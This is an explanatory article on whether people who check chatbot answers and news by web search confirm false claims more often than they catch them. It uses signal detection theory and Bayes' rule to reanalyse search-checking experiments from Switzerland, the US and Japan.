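# Does Checking AI Answers by Web Search Confirm Errors More Easily Than It Catches Them?

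## What it means for a search to confirm or catch an error

A search check means looking a claim up on the web to decide whether to believe it. People check news stories and rumours this way, and now also chatbot answers, which can be fluent and specific but wrong. How well search checks protect users depends on how often they expose wrong answers and how often they make users more confident in them.

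One question in an experiment by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), reported in *The Decision to Verify*, was in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. About half of the 199 participants saw a chatbot answer 2009, which the researchers count as correct, and the rest saw it answer 2000. Nothing about 2000 looks odd, but a user who sees it might still run a search. Estonia created a legal basis for internet access in 2000 but didn't call it a basic human right. France's highest court did in 2009, and Finland gave its citizens a legal right of access in 2010. A hurried reader who finds Estonia and the year 2000 on the same page may well accept the chatbot's answer, while a more careful reader notices the words "basic human right" and finds the French ruling. Of the six questions in the experiment, this one had the most disagreement between sources, and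 participants did worst on it. The researchers concede that 2000 would be right if the question were worded slightly more loosely.

Both of these readers made a search check, and they ended it in different places. To confirm a claim is to end a search check believing it, whether the claim is true or false. To catch an error is to end a search check rejecting a claim that is false. That gives four possible outcomes:

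| | User ends up believing the claim | User ends up rejecting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | True accepted (a correct confirmation) | True rejected (a good answer thrown away) |
| **Claim is false** | False accepted (a false confirmation) | False rejected (a catch) |

A user can catch an error without finding the right answer. If the chatbot wrongly says 2000 and the user switches to 2010, which is also wrong, the user has still caught the chatbot's error. Real users can also stay undecided, but the table has no category for them.

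The wrong year is a hallucination, a false but usually plausible statement that a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give a date only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. They attribute hallucinations partly to the way developers test models, because a test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know" rewards guessing.

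Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Both terms apply whether or not the user checks the answer. A user who accepts the wrong answer "2000" without searching has over-relied, so false confirmation is only one cause of overreliance.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

One question is whether searching helps people accept true claims more than it helps them reject false ones, which compares two improvements. Another is whether people who search for a false claim end up confirming it more often than catching it. This second question concerns only false claims, and its answer depends on what people believe after searching, regardless of how much their beliefs changed.

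The answers can differ, as two hypothetical groups illustrate. Each group judges 100 true claims and 100 false ones, before and after searching. At first, the guessers have no idea which claims are true and believe half of them, while the believers accept most of them.

| | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | False claims believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessers, before | 50 | 50 | 50 |
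| Guessers, after | 85 | 60 | 40 |
| Believers, before | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Believers, after | 85 | 45 | 55 |

Searching improved the guessers' judgement of true claims by 35 points and of false claims by only 10, yet they still caught more false claims (60) than they confirmed (40). It helped the believers more with false claims (25 points) than with true ones (5 points), but they still confirmed more false claims than they caught.

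*Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news* (Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with students in which the share of true items judged correctly rose from 19% to 88%, while the share of false items caught fell from 96% to 80%.

Whether searching makes people worse at rejecting falsehoods is a separate question. The catch rate of 80% is a large majority, but it is lower than 96%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Measuring harm requires comparing searchers with people who did not search, or with themselves beforehand, as well as knowing their catch rate after the search.

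### Discrimination and threshold

Searching may have produced the guessers' lopsided gains by making them better at telling true claims from false ones, by making them more willing to believe claims of any kind, or both. Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone sounded.

The theory assumes that every claim leaves a person with some amount of felt evidence for its truth. True claims leave more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some falsehoods look better supported than some truths. The person sets a cut-off and believes any claim with evidence above it. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for true claims and the average for false claims, in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative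 to the midpoint between those two averages.

Nobody can observe felt evidence directly, but two shares are enough to work out both measures. Let H be the share of true claims that a person accepts, and F the share of false claims that the person accepts. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

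The function z takes a share and gives the point that has that share of the area under the bell curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell true claims from false ones, and a larger d′ means that the person tells them apart better. A positive c means that the person wants a lot of evidence before calling a claim true, and a negative c means that little evidence is enough. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

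*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example about memory for faces that also works for claims, with the same numbers. Person A accepts 84% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones, while person B accepts 98% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. With equal numbers of true and false claims, A is right 84% of the time and B 74%. Both tell true claims from false ones equally well (d′ is about 2 for each), but B needs less evidence to accept a claim (c is about −1 for B and 0 for A). If these were search checks, A would catch 84 of every 100 false claims and B only 50.

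Before searching, the guessers had a d′ and a c of 0. Afterwards, their H was 0.85 and their F was 0.40, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −0.4. Searching both sharpened their discrimination and lowered their threshold. If it had sharpened their discrimination by the same amount without changing their threshold, they would have accepted 74 of the true claims and caught 74 of the false ones. Because their threshold dropped, they caught 14 fewer false claims than that.

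The formulas also show when most false claims get through. This happens when F is greater than one half, and therefore when z(F) is positive. Solving the two equations for z(F) gives

z(F) = −c − d′/2

so a person confirms more falsehoods than they catch exactly when c is lower than −d′/2. Wixted's person B, with a d′ of 2 and a c of −1, sits right on that line. Someone with good discrimination has to be very credulous before searching confirms most of the false claims they look up. For someone with no discrimination, the slightest lean towards belief is enough. Lopsided gains take much less: a group that starts as the guessers did will gain more on true claims than on false ones whenever its c ends up below 0.

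The separation requires that the evidence for true and for false claims follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect, and it cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers. Shares of exactly 0 or 1 need a correction before use because z is infinite there. Stanislaw and Todorov also advise against pooling the answers of people who differ in discrimination or threshold, which is a reason for caution with any d′ calculated from a study's overall percentages.

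Even so, a single accuracy figure is worse because it mixes the two quantities together. Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, measure them separately for true and false information about Russia's war against Ukraine. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for separating them when people make decisions with the help of AI, because accuracy and agreement with the system do not show whether its design has changed how much evidence people demand.

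### How far a search result should move a belief

Signal detection theory describes a person's judgements over many claims. For the worth of a single search result, the tool is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

odds after the search = odds before the search × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 that an answer is right are the same as a probability of 75%. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the search result is if the claim is true than if it is false:

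likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the claim is false)

Suppose that a user gives the answer "2000" odds of 3 to 1 of being right, or 75%, and then finds a page that agrees with it. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that a search on a true answer finds an agreeing page 90% of the time. If a search on a false answer does so 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the odds rise only to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. If a search on a false answer does so only 9% of the time, the ratio is 10, and the odds rise to 30 to 1, or about 97%. The page could be identical in both cases. Its value as evidence depends on how easily a false answer would also have found support, which the user cannot tell from the page. A search that finds nothing usually has a likelihood ratio below 1, which lowers the odds.

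The odds before the search should reflect the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. Yazan and colleagues made their chatbot wrong half the time, so a participant who knew the design would have started at odds of 1 to 1. If a chatbot errs once in twenty answers, the starting odds should be 19 to 1 that an answer is right. The user should then conclude that the answer is probably wrong only if the search result is more than 19 times as probable when the answer is false as when it is true.

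When a chatbot is mostly right, a user with a low threshold for believing its answers will be right more often than a sceptic who is equally good at telling true answers from false ones. The only drawback of the low threshold is that the user accepts more false answers. If the purpose of checking is to find those, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the checking works.

### Search checks as human oversight

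That purpose is the one that matters for human oversight. Laws and guidelines call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) defines effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly counts oversight as effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

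A chatbot usually has no appointed overseer, so human oversight means that the person who asked the question judges the answer and avoids believing, repeating or acting on a wrong one. By the EDPS standard, running a search does not in itself count as effective oversight, but catching an error does. A false confirmation undermines oversight because the user now has a source to back up the error.

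*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which includes noticing that something is wrong, and intervention, which means having the power and the means to stop or change it. A chatbot user can often intervene just by ignoring the answer, so nearly all the difficulty is in monitoring. The user must be able to find the signs of an error and recognise them. In the internet-access example, the French ruling is not hard to find, but the user has to see that it contradicts the chatbot and that Estonia's law does not make the answer correct.

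Work on oversight usually treats the error as the signal to detect, so a "hit" is a caught error, whereas H in the formulas above is the share of true claims accepted. Discrimination is the same under either labelling, but c changes sign. Wixted's person B, who has a c of −1 as a judge of truth, has a c of +1 as a detector of errors, meaning that B is reluctant to flag a claim as an error.

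## The experiment with students checking news

The idea that searching confirms truths more readily than it exposes falsehoods comes from an experiment by Bouleimen and colleagues. They began it in November 2020 with 261 students in Italy and Switzerland. The students read six news items, each with a headline and a short lead, and rated how likely each was to be true on a four-point scale. The researchers invited them to search the web freely for each item and then rate it again.

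Three of the items were true but so strange that a reader could easily take them for hoaxes. The other three, including one about coconut oil, were false and absurd.

Many students did not take up the invitation. Only 183 of the 261 searched for at least one item, and overall the students searched a little under 40% of the time. Between 87 and 109 students looked up any given item. These counts add up to 284 searches on false items and 286 on true ones, or about three for each student who searched at all. (The paper's text gives a total of 581 searches, 11 more than the counts for the separate items.)

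The researchers split the scale at its midpoint to report how often students were right. They counted a rating in the upper half as believing the item and a rating in the lower half as rejecting it.

| | Before searching | After searching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True items believed | 19% | 88% | +69 points |
| False items rejected | 96% | 80% | −16 points |
| Average of the two | 57.5% | 84% | +26.5 points |

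The students were right far more often after searching, and all of the improvement came from the true items.

### The items left almost no room to improve on false news

Before searching, the students accepted 19% of the true items and 4% of the false ones, or about one item in nine overall, although half of the items were true. That is a sensible reaction to six outlandish headlines, but it left much more room for improvement on the true items. Accuracy could rise by 81 points on those and by only 4 on the false ones. A search that always led to the right verdict would therefore have produced a gain about twenty times as large on the true items as on the false ones.

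The contrast between the students' large gain on true items and small loss on false ones is partly a product of where they started. If they had ignored whatever they found and tossed a coin for their second rating, belief in the true items would have risen from 19% to 50%, a gain of 31 points, and rejection of the false items would have fallen from 96% to 50%, a loss of 46. Comparing only those changes would suggest that coin tossing helps people to recognise true news and stops them from recognising false news. The students did much better than a coin on both kinds of item, so their searches clearly informed them.

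Different items could have reversed the contrast. If the researchers had chosen dull true stories and believable false ones, the students would probably have accepted most of both at first, as the hypothetical "believers" did earlier, and most of the room for improvement would have been on the false items.

Comparing the final ratings avoids this problem. After searching, the students misjudged 12% of the true items and 20% of the false ones. That 8-point gap fits the paper's title, *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news*, which implies that searching is less likely to lead them to reject false news. But the gap is much smaller than the one between +69 and −16, and with three items of each kind, it could easily depend on which stories the researchers picked. The students caught 80% of the false items, so a reader would be mistaken to take the title to mean that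 searching usually failed to expose false news in this experiment.

The lack of room to improve explains why ratings of the false items made no sizeable gain, but not why they got worse. Some of the drop may be ordinary wavering. When 96% of ratings are on the right side, almost any change of mind is for the worse, so people who rate the same items twice will do a little worse the second time even if they learn nothing in between. Only a group of students who rated the items twice without searching could have shown whether wavering could produce a drop of 16 points.

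### The significance test and the percentages measure different things

Bouleimen and colleagues tested whether the ratings of the false items had changed and found no significant difference (p = 0.79). If there were no real change, a difference at least as large as the one observed would be expected 79% of the time, so the result gives no reason to think that the ratings changed. This is odd given a drop from 96% to 80%.

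This happens because the test compares average ratings on the four-point scale, while the percentages depend only on which side of the middle each rating falls. The average can stay the same while many people cross the middle, if others move the opposite way within their own half. The table gives an invented example with 100 students, rated from 1 (most disbelieving) to 4 (most believing).

| Rating | Students before | Students after |
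|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 66 |
| 2 | 46 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average rating** | **1.54** | **1.54** |
| **Share rejecting the item** | **96%** | **80%** |

In the example, searching makes 16 more students certain that the item is false and persuades another 16 that it is probably true. These changes cancel out in the average. Something similar probably happened in the experiment, since the percentages and the p-value are hard to reconcile otherwise. If so, searching strengthened some students' disbelief but persuaded a minority, and that minority matters most for the study of false confirmations.

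The p-value therefore does not test whether the fall from 96% to 80% was due to chance. A rough calculation suggests that it was not. In 284 searches on false items, the remainder grew from 4%, or about 11 beliefs, to 20%, or about 57, and random variation would very rarely produce such an increase. The calculation is rough because many students rated more than one false item, so the 284 judgements are not independent. The researchers also report that 19% of opinions on false items moved in the wrong direction, which fits a net loss of 16 points if a few students moved the other way.

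Of the three false items, only the one about coconut oil showed a significant fall in accuracy when the researchers tested the average ratings item by item. That item could account for most of the overall drop. The net loss was about 45 judgements, and for the coconut-oil item to account for all of them, between 40% and 50% of the people who searched for information about it would have had to switch from disbelief to belief. That is a large share, but it is possible for a subject on which the web offers so much enthusiastic and contradictory advice. If this one item caused most of the drop, the experiment is better evidence that searching can backfire on a particular kind of claim than that it generally makes people worse at rejecting false news.

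### Better discrimination and a lower threshold

Signal detection theory can separate changes in the students' discrimination from changes in their threshold. The following figures are calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper.

Before searching, the students accepted 19% of the true items (H = 0.19) and 4% of the false ones (F = 0.04). The corresponding z values are −0.88 and −1.75, so

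d′ = −0.88 − (−1.75) = 0.87

c = −[−0.88 + (−1.75)] / 2 = 1.31 (the unrounded z values give 1.314)

After searching, H was 0.88 and F was 0.20, with z values of 1.175 and −0.842:

d′ = 1.175 − (−0.842) = 2.02

c = −[1.175 + (−0.842)] / 2 = −0.17

Discrimination more than doubled. The threshold dropped by about one and a half standard deviations, from extreme scepticism to a slight lean towards belief.

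The formulas also give the results that each change would have produced without the other.

| | True items believed | False items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before searching (d′ = 0.87, c = 1.31) | 19% | 96% |
| Better discrimination only (d′ = 2.02, c = 1.31) | 38% | 99% |
| Lower threshold only (d′ = 0.87, c = −0.17) | 73% | 61% |
| After searching (d′ = 2.02, c = −0.17) | 88% | 80% |

If the students had become better at telling true items from false ones but stayed as sceptical as before, they would have caught nearly every false item but still dismissed most of the true ones. If they had only become more willing to believe items, they would have accepted 39% of the false ones. Their greater willingness to believe explains most of the gain on true items and all of the loss on false ones. That loss would have been more than twice as large if they had not also become better at telling the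 two apart.

Searching mostly removed a scepticism so strong that it had led the students to reject four out of five true stories. It did not make them gullible, since their threshold after searching, −0.17, is close to neutral. With the same discrimination and a threshold of exactly 0, they would have judged about 84% of both the true and the false items correctly, so their remaining lean towards belief lowered their accuracy on the false items by only about 4 points. They would have confirmed more falsehoods than they caught only if their threshold had been below −1.01.

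Still, the change affects how far one can trust a student's verdict. Students rarely believed items before searching and commonly did afterward, but their belief was no better a guide to the truth. About 83% of the items they believed before searching were true, compared with about 81% of those they believed afterward. Their rejections did become more reliable, since only 54% of the items they rejected before searching were false, compared with 87% afterward. These percentages apply to a set of items of which half are false, and would change if that proportion did.

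The calculation pools students who surely differed in both discrimination and threshold, which Stanislaw and Todorov advise against. It also depends heavily on the small share of false items that students believed at the start. If that share had been 2% instead of 4%, the initial d′ would have been about 1.18, and at 6% about 0.68. In either case discrimination rises and the threshold falls by well over one standard deviation, so the direction of both changes is secure, though their exact size is uncertain.

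### What the design leaves open

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group that did not search. Before giving a second rating, each student had searched, but had also seen the item again, had more time to think, and perhaps begun to suspect that the researchers would not ask again about a plainly false story. People also tend to find a claim slightly more believable when they meet it again. These influences could have lowered the threshold even without a search. They are less likely to explain the better discrimination, because rereading a strange headline gives a student little new information about whether it is true. Larger experiments by Kevin Aslett and colleagues do include people who did not search.

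Self-selection also limits the results after searching, which cover only the students who chose to search. A student who found an item too silly to look up gave no second rating. If the students who searched for the false items were more curious or less certain than the others, the 80% catch rate is a poor guide to how the others would have done. It also doesn't measure how many falsehoods a group would catch in practice, because people can't catch a falsehood by searching if they don't look it up.

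The researchers recorded the students' browsing but did not analyse the logs for this paper, so it reports what the students believed before and after a search but not what happened during it. The logs could have shown whether the students who came to believe a false item had landed on a page that endorsed it, misread a page that debunked it, or seen only a list of headlines. Each of these failures would call for a different remedy.

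Bouleimen and colleagues also found that the students changed their minds about a specific item more often than about its broader topic. Students who said they got their information from books and from browsing the internet judged the items most accurately. This is a correlation, so it cannot show that either habit makes people better judges.

The experiment took place about two years before the release of ChatGPT. The students checked stories presented as news, using search results pages that had no answers written by a language model. All six stories were surprising, which made the students sceptical from the start. A chatbot's wrong answer often looks ordinary, and if someone already believes it, a search can reduce their scepticism much less and improve their judgement much more.

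### Other searches by Swiss participants

Searching also helped people judge whether social media posts were correct in a laboratory experiment reported in *Misinformation on social media* (Kessler, 2025), although the benefit varied by topic. Kessler tracked the eye movements of 86 participants in Switzerland as they read accurate and misleading posts about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and recorded their screens as they searched. The earlier studies Kessler reviews also had mixed results. In a study of misleading videos about COVID-19 vaccination, people who went on to search rarely chose misleading pages and had more favourable attitudes to vaccination afterwards. A study of climate-change denial found no such benefit from searching.

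Several members of the team behind the student experiment later looked more closely at how young people search. Hermida, Botturi and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Online Search Success from Self-Reported Skills, Search Behavior, Domain Knowledge*, recruited participants through Swiss schools and gave them questions that each had one correct answer. The participants, whose average age was 19, searched on their own computers while a browser plug-in logged their queries and the pages they visited. Each question asked for advice to a friend:

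| The friend's question | Correct advice | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a 13-year-old with asthma start a vegan diet? | No | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Is it safe to eat a home-made pesto dinner, given that basil can be poisonous? | Yes | 71% | 16% | 9% |
| Should someone move to Scandinavia because climate change will spread tropical diseases? | No | 23% | 30% | 40% |

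The remaining answers were incoherent. Of the 102 participants who finished all three tasks, 7% got everything right and 17% got nothing fully right.

The study cannot show whether searching changed anyone's mind, because participants did not answer the questions before searching. But answering the basil and climate questions was close to checking a misleading claim, and the results on the two were very different. Both questions start from a worry with some basis in fact, and the searcher has to find out that the fact does not justify the conclusion. For basil, the searcher has to learn that the amount in a plate of pesto is harmless. For the climate question, a participant could easily find pages confirming that warming helps tropical diseases spread, and still have to work out that this is no reason to move north. Tiredness may have contributed to the poor results on the climate question,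 because a technical error put it last for everyone.

Participants' confidence in their search skills had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the number of questions they answered correctly. On the diet and climate questions, those who gave more weight to superficial signs of credibility, such as a page's length, design or place at the top of the results, were less likely to be right. Hermida and colleagues also found that, on the climate question, participants who knew little about the subject tended to answer better the more they reworded their queries. Those who said they knew a lot tended to answer worse with more rewording, perhaps because they overestimated their knowledge or because each new search turned up another mixture of reliable and doubtful pages.

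## Larger experiments on searching to check news

The student experiment used six hand-picked stories and lacked a comparison group of people who did not search. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five larger experiments with American adults. The researchers chose the articles by a fixed rule, and two of the experiments had a separate group that was not asked to search. In all five, searching made people more likely to call a false article true.

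For most of the experiments, the researchers took the most popular article of the past 24 hours from each of five groups of news sites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no clear politics. Participants read an article on its original site and judged whether its central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers, usually five per article, did the same, and the researchers classified each article by the fact-checkers' most common verdict. "False" below includes "misleading".

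In Study 1, which ran from November 2019 to January 2020, the researchers asked a random group to search before judging an article and didn't ask the others to. In Study 2, participants judged an article, then searched and judged it again, which the researchers saw as a harder test because people like to stay consistent. Study 3 repeated Study 2 with new participants and the same articles a few months later, when fact-checkers and reputable outlets had had time to respond. For Study 4, in May and June 2020, the researchers chose only articles about COVID-19, which reliable outlets were covering heavily. In Study 5, in 2021, they returned to separate groups and required the searchers to use Google and install a browser extension that recorded their search results.

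| Study | Age of the articles | People who judged false articles | Comparison | Change in share calling false articles true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours | 1,748 | Separate group not asked to search | +5.7 points |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours | 1,010 | Same people before searching | +7.1 points |
| 3 | 3 to 5 months | 982 | Same people before searching | +6.6 points |
| 4 | Up to 72 hours | 386 | Same people before searching | +6.7 points |
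| 5 | Up to 72 hours | 1,072 | Separate group not asked to search | +10.7 points |

All five increases are statistically significant, though those in Studies 1 and 4 only barely (p = 0.037 and p = 0.045). When participants rated the same articles on a seven-point scale, the increases in Studies 1 and 5 were not significant. Aslett and colleagues suspect the effect was largest in Study 5 because they could check that participants had searched before paying them in full.

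### Relative and absolute effects

Aslett and colleagues describe the result of Study 1 as a 19% increase in the probability of rating a false article as true. This increase is relative to the share who believed false articles without being asked to search, not a rise of 19 percentage points. The rise was 5.7 percentage points, which implies that belief went from about 30% to about 36%. A 2024 column on TechCentral gives the result in this clearer form.

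Relative figures can also put the studies in the wrong order. The relative increase was slightly smaller in Study 3 (18%) than in Study 1 (19%), but the increase in percentage points was larger (6.6 against 5.7). The relative figure was smaller because more people in Study 3, about 37%, believed the articles to begin with.

Of every 100 people asked to search in Study 1, about 36 believed a false article, and about 30 would probably have believed it without searching. The other 64 rejected it or stayed undecided.

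### Where the new believers came from

These net changes combine shifts in both directions. In Study 2, 17.6% of people who had rightly rejected a false article changed their verdict to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed theirs to "false or misleading".

The two percentages are shares of different groups, so they don't show that searching misled three people for every one it corrected. About 32% of the 1,010 participants, or 323 people, believed the article at first, and searching corrected 5.8% of them, or about 19 people. If 450 of the others had rejected it and the rest were undecided, searching would have misled 17.6% of the rejecters, or 79 people, which is about four for every one it corrected. If 900 of 1,000 people had started as believers and 100 as rejecters, the same percentages would mean that searching corrected 52 people and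 misled 18. Searching corrects more people than it misleads when believers outnumber rejecters by more than about three to one. That may well be the case among users of a chatbot that is usually right, so searching might not do net harm there even if the rates of switching carried over to chatbot answers.

After searching, more of the undecided participants moved to "true" than to "false or misleading". Some of the same researchers looked at this more closely in *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). They found that asking people to search raised the share who called false articles true by 5.9 points but had no detectable effect on the share who called them false. On balance, the increase came from people who would otherwise have said that they could not tell.

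That experiment's design and results almost match those of Study 1, so the two papers probably share data, and the second should not count as an independent replication. It does help rule out the explanation that people were searching for support for their own politics. If they were, the effect should have been strongest when an article suited their views. It was 9 points for those readers and 12 points for readers whose politics clashed with the article, a difference that was not statistically significant.

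### Belief in true news

Searching also raised belief in true articles, but the effect depended heavily on where they came from.

| Study | False articles | All true articles | True, mainstream sites | True, low-quality sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.7 | +7.2 | +4.5 | +10.5 |
| 2 | +7.1 | +2.1 (n.s.) | −2.4 (n.s.) | +8.1 |
| 3 | +6.6 | +4.7 | about 0 (n.s.) | +11.5 |
| 4 | +6.7 | +3.0 (n.s.) | about 0 (n.s.) | +8.5 |
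| 5 | +10.7 | +15 | +9.1 | +23 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people calling an article true, and "n.s." marks changes that are not statistically significant. Some of the results for mainstream news may be weak because between 65% and 80% of people already believed those articles without a prompt to search, which left little room for an increase.

These experiments reproduced only part of the asymmetry in the student study. As in that study, searching made people readier to believe, which helped them with true stories and hurt them with false ones. But unlike the students, most of these participants did not become much better at telling the two apart. If people in Study 1 believed 60% of the true articles without being asked to search, searching would have raised H from 0.60 to 0.67 and F from 0.30 to 0.36. Discrimination (d′) would have barely changed, from 0.78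 to 0.81, while the threshold (c) would have fallen from 0.14 to −0.04. In Studies 2 and 4, belief rose more for false articles than for true ones, so discrimination, if anything, got worse.

Searching looks better when the comparison is limited to articles from low-quality sources. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues note in *Do Your Own Research*, an earlier version of the five-study paper, that all but two of the false articles came from such sources. The fairest comparison for those is with true articles from similar sources, and in every study belief in the true articles rose more than belief in the false ones. Looking up a story from an unfamiliar website seems to help readers judge whether it is true, but not enough to offset their greater readiness to believe.

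The harm depends on the share of articles that are false. If 10 of 100 articles are false, the effects in Study 1 would add about 6.5 correct confirmations and 0.6 false ones. If 50 are false, they would add 3.6 correct confirmations and 2.9 false ones. In both cases, searching is not a good way to find the false articles.

### Weak points in the five studies

The instructions may have encouraged belief. The researchers asked people to find evidence about the claim from another source and, if they could find nothing trustworthy, to look for the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". A cautious person might instead have treated the lack of good sources as a warning. However, the researchers found similar effects in a sixth experiment with different instructions, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole result.

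Study 5 also lost 62% of its search group before the end, compared with 20% of the comparison group, probably because the searchers' browser extension was awkward to use. Those who stayed in the two groups were similar in the traits the researchers measured, but they could have differed in others, such as patience. Studies 2, 3 and 4 avoid this problem by comparing each person's judgments before and after searching. But, like the student experiment, they had no one judge an article twice without searching. The two designs have different flaws and gave similar answers, which is reassuring.

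A more serious worry is that the fact-checkers often disagreed about the labels. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Searching misled people most on the articles that divided the fact-checkers. Aslett and colleagues repeated their analysis using only false articles whose label would stay the same if any one fact-checker changed their verdict. The effects were in the same direction, but in two of the four studies tested this way, the increase in "true" verdicts was no longer statistically significant.

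According to TechCentral, one of the disputed headlines was "Forced vaccinations will control your life, warns religious-liberty group". A reader who searches for that might find that the group did issue the warning, and so call the article true, while the fact-checkers may have been judging the warning itself. Some of the false confirmations in these studies could therefore be disagreements about what an article claimed.

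### Experiments in which searching reduced false belief

*Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* (Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki, 2021) reported the opposite result in Japan. The study used a rumour that more than 20% of people on welfare were Zainichi Koreans, Korean citizens with long-term residence in the country. The true figure was about 1.7%. In 2015, 257 people searched online to check whether the rumour was true, while 253 others looked up an unrelated claim about online shopping. Everyone had to spend at least five minutes searching. Afterwards, 25.6% of the first group believed the rumour, compared with 37.9% of the second.

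They repeated the experiment in 2017 with 2,189 people and varied the instructions:

| Instruction | Believed the rumour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Search for the unrelated claim | 43% |
| Find out whether the rumour is true | 36% |
| Find information that is as objectively accurate as possible | 33% |
| Find information that is as agreeable as possible | 28% |

People who disliked South Korea accounted for nearly all of the improvement, although the researchers had expected them to find support for the rumour and believe it more. In the 2015 experiment, their estimated rate of belief was 50% without a search for the rumour and 26% with one. Among people with warmer feelings towards South Korea, the rate was about the same without a search (23%) as with one (25%). People who looked up the rumour also came away with slightly colder feelings towards Koreans. They had found that it was false,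 but had read a good deal of hostile material in the process.

This is strong evidence that a search can correct a false belief, but it concerns a single false claim. Without true claims for comparison, it can't show whether searching helped people tell true claims from false ones or simply made them more sceptical.

In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, Kessler and Humprecht (2023) showed 105 people in Zurich one of three misleading videos about vaccination and then let them search for as long as they liked. On a five-point scale, the average credibility rating fell from 2.2 before the search to 1.9 afterwards for the video's content, and from 2.3 to 1.9 for its speaker. But 87% of the participants were vaccinated, and most had doubted the videos from the start, so searching mainly deepened a disbelief they already had. The study also had no comparison group that rated the video twice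 without searching.

Participants' faith in the vaccines also rose, from 4.10 before the video to 4.25 after it and 4.32 after the search. Most of this rise came before anyone searched, apparently because the video provoked people who supported vaccination. The credibility ratings are therefore better evidence that searching helps than the change in attitudes is.

Advice on how to check may help as well. Tu (2024), in *Empowering social media users*, gave some of 636 participants a fact-checking guide, which made them more sceptical of news posts and more likely to verify them. After verifying, people rated true news as more accurate than before and false news as less accurate. The five American studies largely failed to find this improvement in telling true news from false, although it too comes from comparing the same people before and after verifying.

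People judge news much more accurately when someone else has already done the checking. Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, gave some participants a button that showed the correct verdict, "True" or "False", for up to nine of 18 news items. Accuracy was 54% without the button and 72% with it. Those with the button used it on about 40% of the items. If they got all of those right and 54% of the rest, they would have scored 72%, so they evidently had little trouble accepting a plain verdict. With a web search, people usually have to work out the verdict themselves from pages that may disagree.

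### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation is that the searches in Japan and Zurich turned up better evidence. Official statistics refuted the Japanese rumour, and most participants named a neutral, factual website as the most useful one they found. In Zurich, only about 8% of the web pages people read contained completely false claims. The American participants mostly looked up stories a day or two old. Fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear, and most false stories never get one. In Study 5, the increase in belief was concentrated among people whose results included unreliable sites.

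The age of a claim cannot fully explain the results. In Study 3, people searched for the same articles three to five months later, and belief in the false ones rose almost as much as it had in Study 2. Time helps only if someone publishes a correction that searchers can find. Study 4 shows that wide coverage of the subject is not enough either. There was plenty of reliable reporting on COVID-19 in 2020, but it did not necessarily address the particular claim a participant was checking.

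Waiting longer may make more difference. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) had a language model write search queries about the false articles from Study 5, more than two years after the articles' publication. The results came from more reliable sites than the original participants had seen, even though the researchers excluded pages newer than the articles. The researchers suggest that publishers had taken down some of the false stories and search engines had demoted others. Using a different search engine and machine-written rather than human queries could also have contributed.

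Elsweiler and colleagues also ran an experiment modelled on Study 5, in which 200 Americans each searched for information about one of four new misleading articles. Afterwards, 59% rejected the article, 31% believed it and the rest could not decide. Because all of them searched, the experiment could not test whether searching made people more or less likely to believe false news.

Most of the evidence on both sides is also old. The Japanese experiments date from 2015 and 2017, the five American studies from 2019 to 2021, and the Zurich study from November 2021. They predate AI summaries in search results, so participants judged a list of links without a ready-made answer above it. Aslett and colleagues warn that changes to search engines could alter their results.

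The choice of claims probably matters as much as their age. Kobayashi and colleagues chose a rumour that a single statistic could disprove. The American studies used a rule that selected whatever articles were popular that day, including some that used real events to tell a misleading story. Searching for information about such an article can easily confirm the real events without showing that the story is misleading.

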